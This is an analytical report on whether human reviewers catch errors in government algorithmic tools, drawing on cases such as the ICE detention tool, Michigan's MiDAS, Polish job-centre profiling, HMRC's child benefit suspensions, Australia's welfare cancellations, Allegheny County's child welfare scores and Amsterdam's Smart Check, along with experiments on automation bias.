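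Chiusi's report also warns that summaries may contain information that was never in the interview, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*. Another of the report's foreword writers, the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart, criticised the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases. In Canada, by contrast, Kémy Adé's refusal letter disclosed the use of AI.

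### How the American tool stopped recommending release

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted the Risk Classification Assessment for people in the custody of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. The software was supposed to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might abscond or endanger others, according to Koulish and Evans (2022). It recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. For a time it could also recommend bond, which is money a person pays as security for turning up in court. An officer then made a decision, which a supervisor could overrule.

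ICE kept the scoring method secret for years. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to obtain and publish it, in *Manipulating Risk*, and concluded that the algorithm depended more on political preferences than on the risks it was supposed to measure.

In the tool's first year, ICE officers overrode nearly 22% of its recommendations, and in nearly 20% of cases it made no recommendation. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6%. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports these figures from a 2015 DHS review.

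Overrides may have fallen because ICE adjusted the tool to recommend what officers were already doing, rather than because the tool had become more accurate. Later research found that officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, so most of the early overrides were probably decisions to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. If so, ICE could have reduced overrides just by making the tool recommend detention more often.

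ICE then removed the tool's bond option in 2015, according to records that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained under freedom of information law (The Intercept, 2020). In 2017 it also removed the option to recommend release. DHS said it made the 2017 change to match President Donald Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing migrants while their cases were pending, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. Officers who wanted to release someone then had to override the software manually, the NYCLU explains.

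The 2017 change allowed an unusually good test of how much a recommendation influences officials. Because the change was sudden, the people ICE arrested just before it should have resembled those it arrested just afterwards. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compared decisions before and after the change and found that it cut releases from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

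Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, even though it now recommended detention for people it would once have recommended releasing. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Some of the remaining releases presumably came from cases that the tool had referred to a supervisor without a recommendation.

After the change, a recommendation to detain was weaker evidence of a person's risk, because low-risk people received it too. An officer using the tool only to judge risk should therefore have departed from it far more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that officers followed it because they lacked independence, and notes that front-line law enforcement officers respond to the incentives their supervisors set. Some officers may also have trusted the software too much or not known about the change.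 Releases would have fallen in either case, so the finding cannot fully separate obedience from automation bias.

ICE could probably also have reduced releases with a written order, but changing the software was less visible. The tool still produced a "risk" recommendation for each person, which made a general policy look like thousands of individual assessments.

Other researchers put more of the blame on officers. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the New York City area, found that ICE routinely detained low-risk migrants and accused officers of manipulating the tool. *The Human Factor* points to the preferences of ICE agents and to the circumstances in which the agency edited the algorithm. These explanations are compatible if officers had favoured detention from the start and the agency then removed the recommendations that conflicted with that preference.

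### Rules, effort and records

| Tool | Who could change its rules | What it took to disagree | What records exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK visa streaming tool | Ministers for the nationality list, officials for other criteria | A manager's approval | Grant rates by colour |
| IPIC | Home Office staff | An explanation for each rejection | The explanations |
| US Risk Classification Assessment | ICE, following presidential policy | A manual override, which a supervisor could reverse | Override rates and data on individual decisions |

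The Home Office invited British visa officers to comment on the risk profiles and expected them to be the first to notice when one was wrong. An officer who kept granting applications rated red from the same group therefore had a way to get the rating changed, but not to change the ministers' list of nationalities.

Requiring a manager's approval did not stop British officers from granting more than half of African applications rated red. The American results suggest that the requirement is a much greater obstacle when officers expect a refusal. An agency should therefore record how often its reviewers override the software, and how often and in which direction supervisors reverse them, to learn whether reviewers are free to disagree.

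Those records still would not show whether the overrides were correct. ICE can find out whether a person it released attended the next hearing, and the Home Office can try to find out whether a visitor left on time. But neither agency can observe what a person would have done if the officer had decided the other way. If ICE detains nearly everyone, it will have almost no evidence that low-risk people can safely go free, and the few people it releases will include some who abscond.

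## What happened when other benefits agencies cut back or hurried human checks?

In the British and American immigration systems, an official still decided each case, even when it was hard to disagree with the software. Michigan's unemployment agency let its computer issue fraud findings for almost two years without anyone checking them, and staff who later reviewed them reversed 93%. Poland's job centres, the British tax authority and the Australian government all kept a person in the process. But the Polish clerks had little time, the British staff worked without a record that would have cleared thousands of families, and the Australian officials considered only one of the two questions the law required them to consider.

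### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling unemployment claims in 2013. State officials credited it with saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). When records about a claim conflicted, for instance over wages, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire about the conflict and whether they had meant to mislead the agency. Claimants had ten days to reply, and the questionnaire often went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not answer, or if the software classed an answer as a sign of intent, it recorded a finding of fraud, for which the penalty could be four times the overpayment.

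An honest mistake can cause an overpayment, but fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is very poor evidence of that.

No employee had to look at these cases before the finding took effect. Government Technology reported that MiDAS ran this way from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and covered cases dating back to 2007, so some people had to account for wages from years earlier. The agency's staff also found old cases hard, partly because they had to work with converted data. Old cases made up a third of the agency's workload in 2014.

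State auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Like the complaints about Robodebt, these appeals could not establish the overall error rate.

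The state's review is better evidence because the agency reopened the cases itself. Michigan Building Trades reported in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* that the agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings the software made alone and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud. Some of the people in those cases may still have been overpaid by mistake.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but the 93% does not apply to all of them. Staff had taken some part in about 28,000. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of those by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

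Cases with staff involvement had about half the error rate of cases without it, though staff may not account for the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and the ones they handled may have been stronger to begin with. Nearly half of the reviewed findings were still wrong, mainly because of income averaging, which also caused errors in Robodebt. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages.

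Averaging income produced false debts in Australia. In Michigan, it could also make a truthful statement about weeks without work look like a lie and lead to a fraud accusation.

People whom MiDAS had accused, and the journalists and lawyers who took up their cases, brought the problem to light. The review followed pressure from federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, according to a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In 2017 the state settled a lawsuit brought by several residents and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organisation. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said the agreement reflected many changes it had already made. Since August 2015 it had required trained staff to review every potential fraud case.

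After completing its review, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. It also hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, Bridge Michigan reported.

### Poland's three profiles

According to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, Poland's labour ministry introduced software in May 2014 that scored unemployed people and placed each of them in one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship, a job centre could offer them.

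The score came partly from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the system accepted only fixed answers. It offered 22 possible answers to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. A man might be out of work because he looks after his mother, has no car and lives where the last bus leaves at five. The clerk had to choose one of these as the main obstacle, and that choice could affect the help the man got.

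The software put 2% of unemployed people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Profile III, for those it rated furthest from work, gave access to the fewest programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of programmes to help them find work, with no right to appeal.

The clerk, who could change the profile, was therefore the main protection against a wrong score. The figure most often quoted is that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100. The usual explanations are that they had little time to think about each result, worried about what their superiors would say, and thought the computer's answer was objective. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* argues that such tools often escape attention because they look merely technical, which would also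 have given clerks less reason to question a profile.

Clerks may have used more judgement than the low override figure suggests. A clerk who expected the wrong profile could have picked a different answer during the interview, and the records would not have shown an override.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, drew wider attention to the system with statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It wanted a right to appeal and rules based on more than internal regulations. The scheme ended because its legal basis was weak. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to define what data the job centres collected for profiling, and parliament abolished the scheme the following year. The tribunal did not base its ruling on whether clerks had enough time to check the score.

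### Britain's child benefit suspensions

About 6.9 million families in the United Kingdom receive child benefit, and with some exceptions they must live there. Most never have to reconfirm this before the child turns 16, so HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, could easily miss a family that had moved abroad. In 2024 HMRC tried a new source of evidence, airline passenger data. The Home Office matched claimants against the data and sent HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

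HMRC knew that a match alone proved little. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like a real one, and someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear not to have returned. During the pilot, experienced staff first checked records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct income tax. If these showed that a claimant had kept working in Britain, HMRC did not pursue the case.

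HMRC dropped this initial check when it took the scheme nationwide in August 2025. One parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, said HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" the check, while another (UK Parliament, 2025) said HMRC had excluded it "in order to streamline the process".

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the most convincing account of why HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, when the family's payments would already have stopped. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. The experienced officers HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

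HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions and that staff suspended the payments. But the staff no longer had the evidence that had cleared one in eight matched claimants in the pilot.

Other changes made matters worse. The data now covered apparent absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. People who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a form that HMRC had not tested, with 73 questions instead of the 14 in the pilot.

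By October 2025 HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The audit office compared the outcomes with those of the pilot, as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | National rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
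| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Unresolved | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Altogether, HMRC stopped the payments of 14,156 claimants who turned out to be eligible or whom the PAYE check cleared. Running the check first would have spared many of them, but probably not most. Even if HMRC had cleared the 5,327 claimants who passed the check at the start, it would still have suspended 8,829 eligible claimants. In the pilot, HMRC still suspended payments in 3,656 cases after the PAYE check, and 39% of those claimants were eligible.

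HMRC judged the pilot a success by comparing its share of ineligible claims with the results of other HMRC enquiries, about half of which turned out to involve fraud or error. That comparison is reasonable for choosing whom to ask for evidence, but it is a poor reason to stop their payments before they answer. The pilot's figures may also overstate the number of ineligible claims, since HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond, and some of them may have been eligible.

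The comparison between the two stages is also imperfect. During the rollout, HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and used a simpler version of the PAYE check, so it may have cleared some people who had moved abroad.

Claimants exposed the problem. Families in Northern Ireland were especially likely to be caught, because some flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family never boarded their flight after a child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls increased and reporters and MPs began asking questions. Yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

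HMRC stopped opening them at the end of the month. Its head, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that it had by then confirmed about 15% of the claimants as eligible, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. Based on the pilot, HMRC still expected most of the suspensions to prove correct.

It ran a simplified PAYE check on the open cases and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments with arrears. It also apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63.

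In March 2026 HMRC restarted the scheme with the PAYE check back at the beginning. It now gives families at least a month to respond before suspending payments, and the travel data includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel. The restarted scheme began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

### Australia's missing second question

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Outside job-placement companies record most of these failures, which can eventually lead to a penalty from Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Under the heaviest penalty for repeated failures, a person's benefit was cancelled, and they lost at least four weeks' income and had to apply again.

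Until April 2022, the law said officials "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if they found that the person had repeatedly failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate in that person's circumstances. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment without a good excuse but turn up the same afternoon.

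Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that officials still considered only whether the person had an excuse. If they recorded no excuse, the system immediately cancelled the payment. It made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them in July 2024. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

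Officials had a chance to prevent this while they were drafting the law. DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked what the change from "must" would involve and said it was "critically important" to discuss this. DEWR replied that it did not intend to change existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the error because both agencies assumed automatic cancellation was still lawful.

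Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost ten months to stop the cancellations and did not announce the pause until February 2025. The people affected could not easily find the error themselves, because they knew their payments had stopped but had little reason to suspect that an official should have considered a second question.

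DEWR's later review gives a rough idea of how often asking that question would have changed the outcome. The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By the department's own assessment, then, about two-thirds of the 964 people would have kept their payments. The department had paid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman still considered the process unfair, because people who wanted more had to document losses from up to three years earlier.

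Officials may also lack the facts they need to use their discretion well. The Ombudsman's staff watched Services Australia interview job seekers and saw that the background notes from the outside companies were often minimal and generic. The outcome depended heavily on how well people could explain their troubles to a stranger. This is a serious weakness because 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only 16% of people using the employment services.

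The unlawful type of cancellation remains paused. Simon Duggan, who heads DEWR, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that it would resume only once safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027. The government has set aside A$44 million to repair the system, largely for "human decision-makers", according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

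DEWR confirmed that two other parts of the framework restarted on 26 October 2026. The department can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and cancel payments to people who do not contact employment services within four weeks of being told to. These powers affect far more people than the 985 unlawful cancellations did. Before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under these rules, according to the Antipoverty Centre (2026) in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*.

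DEWR says it has changed the software and improved guidance and training. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports advocates' complaint that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making. They have some reason for doubt, because the 2022 law also required DEWR to adopt digital protections for job seekers, and in late October 2026 the department was still considering comments on a draft.

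### Why the remedies differ

In Michigan, where nobody checked, the 47.5% reversal rate suggests that adding staff would still have left many false accusations unless the staff also stopped averaging wages. In Poland, more time might have helped. A job centre could have tested this by giving clerks longer for a random share of interviews and checking whether they changed more profiles. In Australia, neither more officials nor more time would have been enough, because once an official recorded that someone had no excuse, the software cancelled the payment.

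HMRC's mistake is probably the easiest to repeat. An agency usually runs a pilot with its best staff, then runs short of them when it expands and is most tempted to drop a slow check. The cross-government board that reviewed HMRC's use of the travel data had seen the pilot results, but HMRC did not have to tell it about later changes to the process. The board therefore endorsed a wider rollout on evidence from a process that HMRC had already changed. An agency that removes a check after a pilot should have to run another pilot, or at least seek approval again.

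Starting slowly is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the agency measures the right things. HMRC opened just 200 to 400 enquiries a week for the first six weeks of the rollout and did not spot the problem. It counted ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, but did not measure how long eligible families waited to get their money back.

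## When has human review caught the software's mistakes?

Human review has worked in some places. Dutch tax inspectors rejected most of a risk model's flags, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania often departed from scores that a technical fault had made wrong, and the city of Amsterdam abandoned a welfare fraud model after trying it on real applicants. Each result is a little weaker than it first looks, but together they help explain what reviewers in Michigan, Poland and Australia lacked.

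### Dutch VAT refunds

A Dutch business can claim a refund when it has paid more value-added tax (VAT) on its purchases than it has collected from customers. The tax office cannot check every claim, so it selected some using fixed rules, which it later replaced with a fairly simple risk model. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2019) reported in *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* that the share of selected returns found to contain errors rose from 17% to 34%. The same tax office ran the childcare benefits model during some of the same years.

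The court's full report, *Datagedreven selectie van aangiften door de Belastingdienst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2019), adds that inspectors went from checking 32,000 returns a year to 40,000. At those rates, they would have found errors in about 5,400 returns a year under the old rules and 13,600 with the model, while checking around 26,500 correct returns a year in both cases.

Even with the better model, two in three flags were false positives. They did little harm because being flagged had mild consequences. An inspector started with a desk check using information the office already held, such as the firm's earlier returns, and examined the firm's books only if the desk check gave a reason to. The inspector then decided whether to correct the return and explained any correction to the taxpayer. A late VAT refund could still hurt a small firm, and the auditors did not report how long the checks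 took. By contrast, when the childcare model flagged parents, the same tax office usually withheld their new payment and asked them for documents.

VAT errors are also easier to check than most of what officials have to judge in immigration and benefits cases. An inspector can usually tell from invoices and accounts whether a firm paid the tax it is claiming back. The inspector does not have to predict whether someone will leave the country, or work out whether a wrong answer on a form was deliberate.

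The 34% figure mainly measures how well the model selected returns. It depends on the inspectors' own findings, so it cannot measure how many errors they missed or how many of their corrections were wrong.

The auditors also examined a model for income tax, which worked less well. It scored the return as a whole, without showing which entry looked suspicious. Business owners' returns are often complicated, and inspectors who handled them used the scores very little or not at all. They went back to the old selection rules, which always included a reason. Ignoring a score protects people from its false positives, but it also discards its correct flags. The tax office responded by building separate models for parts of the return, such as the section on the taxpayer's own home, but it did not yet have any for business owners.

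The tax office had trained the income tax model to find only corrections that would bring in more money. However carefully inspectors reviewed the flagged returns, they noticed people who had paid too much only by chance. The junior finance minister accepted the auditors' advice to look for both underpayments and overpayments.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score on its child welfare hotline since August 2016. Call screeners decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. The software gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to be removed from home or named in another report. In the original version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, and the screener then needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

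After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the model had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared screeners' decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

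Screeners investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After the investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the group whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so their decisions are reasonably independent evidence that the screeners had chosen well.

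Besides the score, the screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records on the family, which were correct even where the model had received a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. The researchers thought an explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

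This is more encouraging than many laboratory findings, but it does not show that screeners recognised faulty scores. They may have judged the call and the records as they always had. Their decisions would then have matched the correct score fairly well because it summarised the same records. Even with human review, more than half of the wrongly flagged cases led to an investigation. Some of those families may have needed one, because a correct score below the threshold does not prove that a child is safe.

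Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalyzed the data with more robust methods in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found a slight automation bias in cases where a screener needed a supervisor's approval, though screeners overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

Supervisors, who make the final decision, work quickly. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that two supervisors made 14 decisions during a total of an hour and a half of observation, or about one every six minutes. A screener had already gathered the information and written a recommendation for each decision, so the supervisors could still have reviewed the cases properly in that time.

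*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county that provides stronger evidence that staff can use such a score well. Teams of about five child protection workers had access to a similar tool for a random selection of reported families, but did not have to look at the score or follow it. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. Yet with the tool, the teams investigated the same share of families overall, and no more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool let them concentrate on what the score left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

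The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. It could not include a group in which software decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated that software alone would probably have done worse than workers with the tool, but that estimate comes from a statistical model, not from the experiment.

### Did discretion reduce racial gaps?

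Reducing racial bias was one of Allegheny County's main reasons for adopting its tool, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The researchers' first analysis used data that contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data.

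| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Screeners therefore kept the gap much smaller than it would have been if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. But the gap was almost the same as before the county began using the tool, so their discretion mostly kept the tool from widening it.

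The hypothetical comparison also depends on where the threshold is. Investigating every high-risk child would have meant investigating 58% of all the children, a higher share than the screeners investigated in either racial group. If the county had investigated only the children in the "mandatory" category, the gap would have been 11.7 points. The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. The tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners but now seemed 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was better.

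Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found a larger benefit from the tool, using data from 2010 to 2019, a much longer period than the earlier studies covered. Before the tool's launch, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Comparing outcomes before and after the launch, the researchers found that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and also narrowed the gap in removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution, though the article was peer-reviewed.

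The improvement came mainly from high-risk reports, which the county investigates by default unless a supervisor approves an exception. That suggests the software's default made screeners more consistent. The earlier comparison suggests that the screeners also restrained the software, and both can be true. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool without people. But the comparison is still relevant to any agency considering removing its reviewers.

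### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials caught a problem in a whole system rather than in individual files. The system, a model called Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had previously done. The city wanted it to reduce the number of investigations, find more applications that deserved rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses test results that the city supplied.

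The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%), because it flagged far fewer Dutch people in total. The city had to choose which of these measures to equalise, and it chose the share of each group wrongly flagged, since those people would be investigated unnecessarily.

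It also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, and their biases differed from the model's. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than others. The comparison mattered because the model would replace the caseworkers' own selection. Overall, the model's first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

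Developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, to offset the model's bias against people with non-Western nationalities. This nearly eliminated that bias in tests, but it also made the model more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents.

In 2023 the city tried the revised model on all new applications for about three months. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city also wrote instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much, and trained them to use its output. These safeguards were better than those at most of the agencies discussed so far.

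The results were still poor. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of people. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

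The city could count the model's false positives only because its staff rejected bad flags and recorded the rejections. If they had accepted every flag, the model would have looked accurate. Their judgements were an imperfect standard, since the city admitted that deciding which applications were worth investigating was partly subjective.

The trial had weaknesses too. It put some applicants through unnecessary investigations to produce its evidence, and investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Because the model handled every application, the city also had no caseworker selections from the same months to compare with the model's. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists among its advantages that it selects applications better than staff do.

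Stopping was still the right decision, and an unusual one after years of work. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

### What made review work

In all three places the reviewers had evidence that did not come from the software. Inspectors had a firm's earlier returns, screeners had the call and the family's records, and Amsterdam had its experts' re-examinations. By contrast, when HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of its child benefit process, thousands of families lost their payments before anyone checked the records that would have cleared them.

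Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the software. Requiring a supervisor's approval does not necessarily prevent overrides. Screeners in Allegheny County needed it and still left 34% of flagged cases uninvestigated. But American immigration officers, whose supervisors became more likely to reverse a release, hardly ever rejected a recommendation to detain. Authority over single cases can also be too narrow. Tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt debts could correct the debt in front of them but not the method, whereas Amsterdam could switch off its model.

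A mild or reversible consequence probably does little to help reviewers notice mistakes, but it limits the damage from the ones they miss. Screeners in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, even though neither an unnecessary child welfare investigation nor a missed case of abuse is easy to undo. Canada's rule that visa software can only approve applications also limits the damage from missed mistakes. Families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lacked this protection because they had already spent the money that the tax office reclaimed.

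An agency that measures how well its old process worked can tell whether the new system is an improvement, but the measurement does not help anyone judge a single file. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' performance. The Dutch tax office compared its VAT model with the old selection rules, which is a useful baseline but does not measure human performance. Robodebt's pilot had no independent baseline, so a large number of debts could be mistaken for success.

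These cases do not show how often human review succeeds. Researchers could study the fault in Allegheny County only because the county disclosed it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon, and Amsterdam handed over its documents immediately when reporters asked. Agencies this open may well be more careful than most. Failures are not a representative sample either, because they become public when many people suffer, while a caseworker who corrects an error attracts no attention. To estimate how often its reviewers catch the software's mistakes, an agency would need to have officials decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's result, then count how many of the software's mistakes the original reviewers had caught.

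## Why do reviewers go along with a wrong recommendation?

Reviewers may accept a wrong recommendation because they trust the software, because it fits what they already believe about a group, because they lack the time or information to check it, or because they fear blame for disagreeing. Experiments show fairly clearly that wrong advice makes people more likely to give wrong answers. The popular idea that people defer to machines in particular has less support. Agencies need to know which explanation applies, since a warning about automation bias won't help a caseworker who has no records to check.

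### How many errors a partial check leaves

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its software flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the rest. Reviewers keep all the true flags and clear 30% of the false ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| Still pursued after review | 1,600 | 3,430 |

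Only about one flag in four is right. The reviewers clear 1,470 of the people wrongly flagged, but the agency still wrongly pursues 3,430, more than twice as many as it rightly pursues. The reviewers would have to clear about two-thirds of the false flags, and none of the true ones, for even half of the people pursued to have made a wrong claim.

The agency's records could still look reassuring. Its reviewers overrode 23% of flags, far more than the Polish clerks, who changed fewer than one profile in 100. The software also sorted 94.7% of the claims correctly, because it did not flag 93,100 correct ones. Managers could truthfully tell staff that the software is right about 95% of the time, and a caseworker could easily take this to mean that 95% of its flags are right.

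Police in London similarly overestimated a facial recognition system, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, according to a study cited in Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021).

### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment can separate the four explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
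|---|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | Whether the same wrong advice comes from software or a human expert | People follow the software more often |
| Selective agreement | The ethnicity or nationality of the person in the file | People follow wrong advice more often when it fits a stereotype |
| Lack of time or information | The time allowed, or access to the original records | People make fewer mistakes with more time or better records |
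| Fear of blame | Whether a supervisor sees or must approve an override | People disagree more when it cannot count against them |

Several of these causes can operate at once, as they may have done when American immigration officers followed their detention tool.

### Do people defer to machines, or to their own beliefs?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared advice from software and from people in three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In samples of 605 and 904 citizens, the researchers found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

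The comparison is evidence against a special deference to machines, but not against over-reliance in general. Participants could have followed wrong advice from both advisers too often, and the comparison would still have shown no difference.

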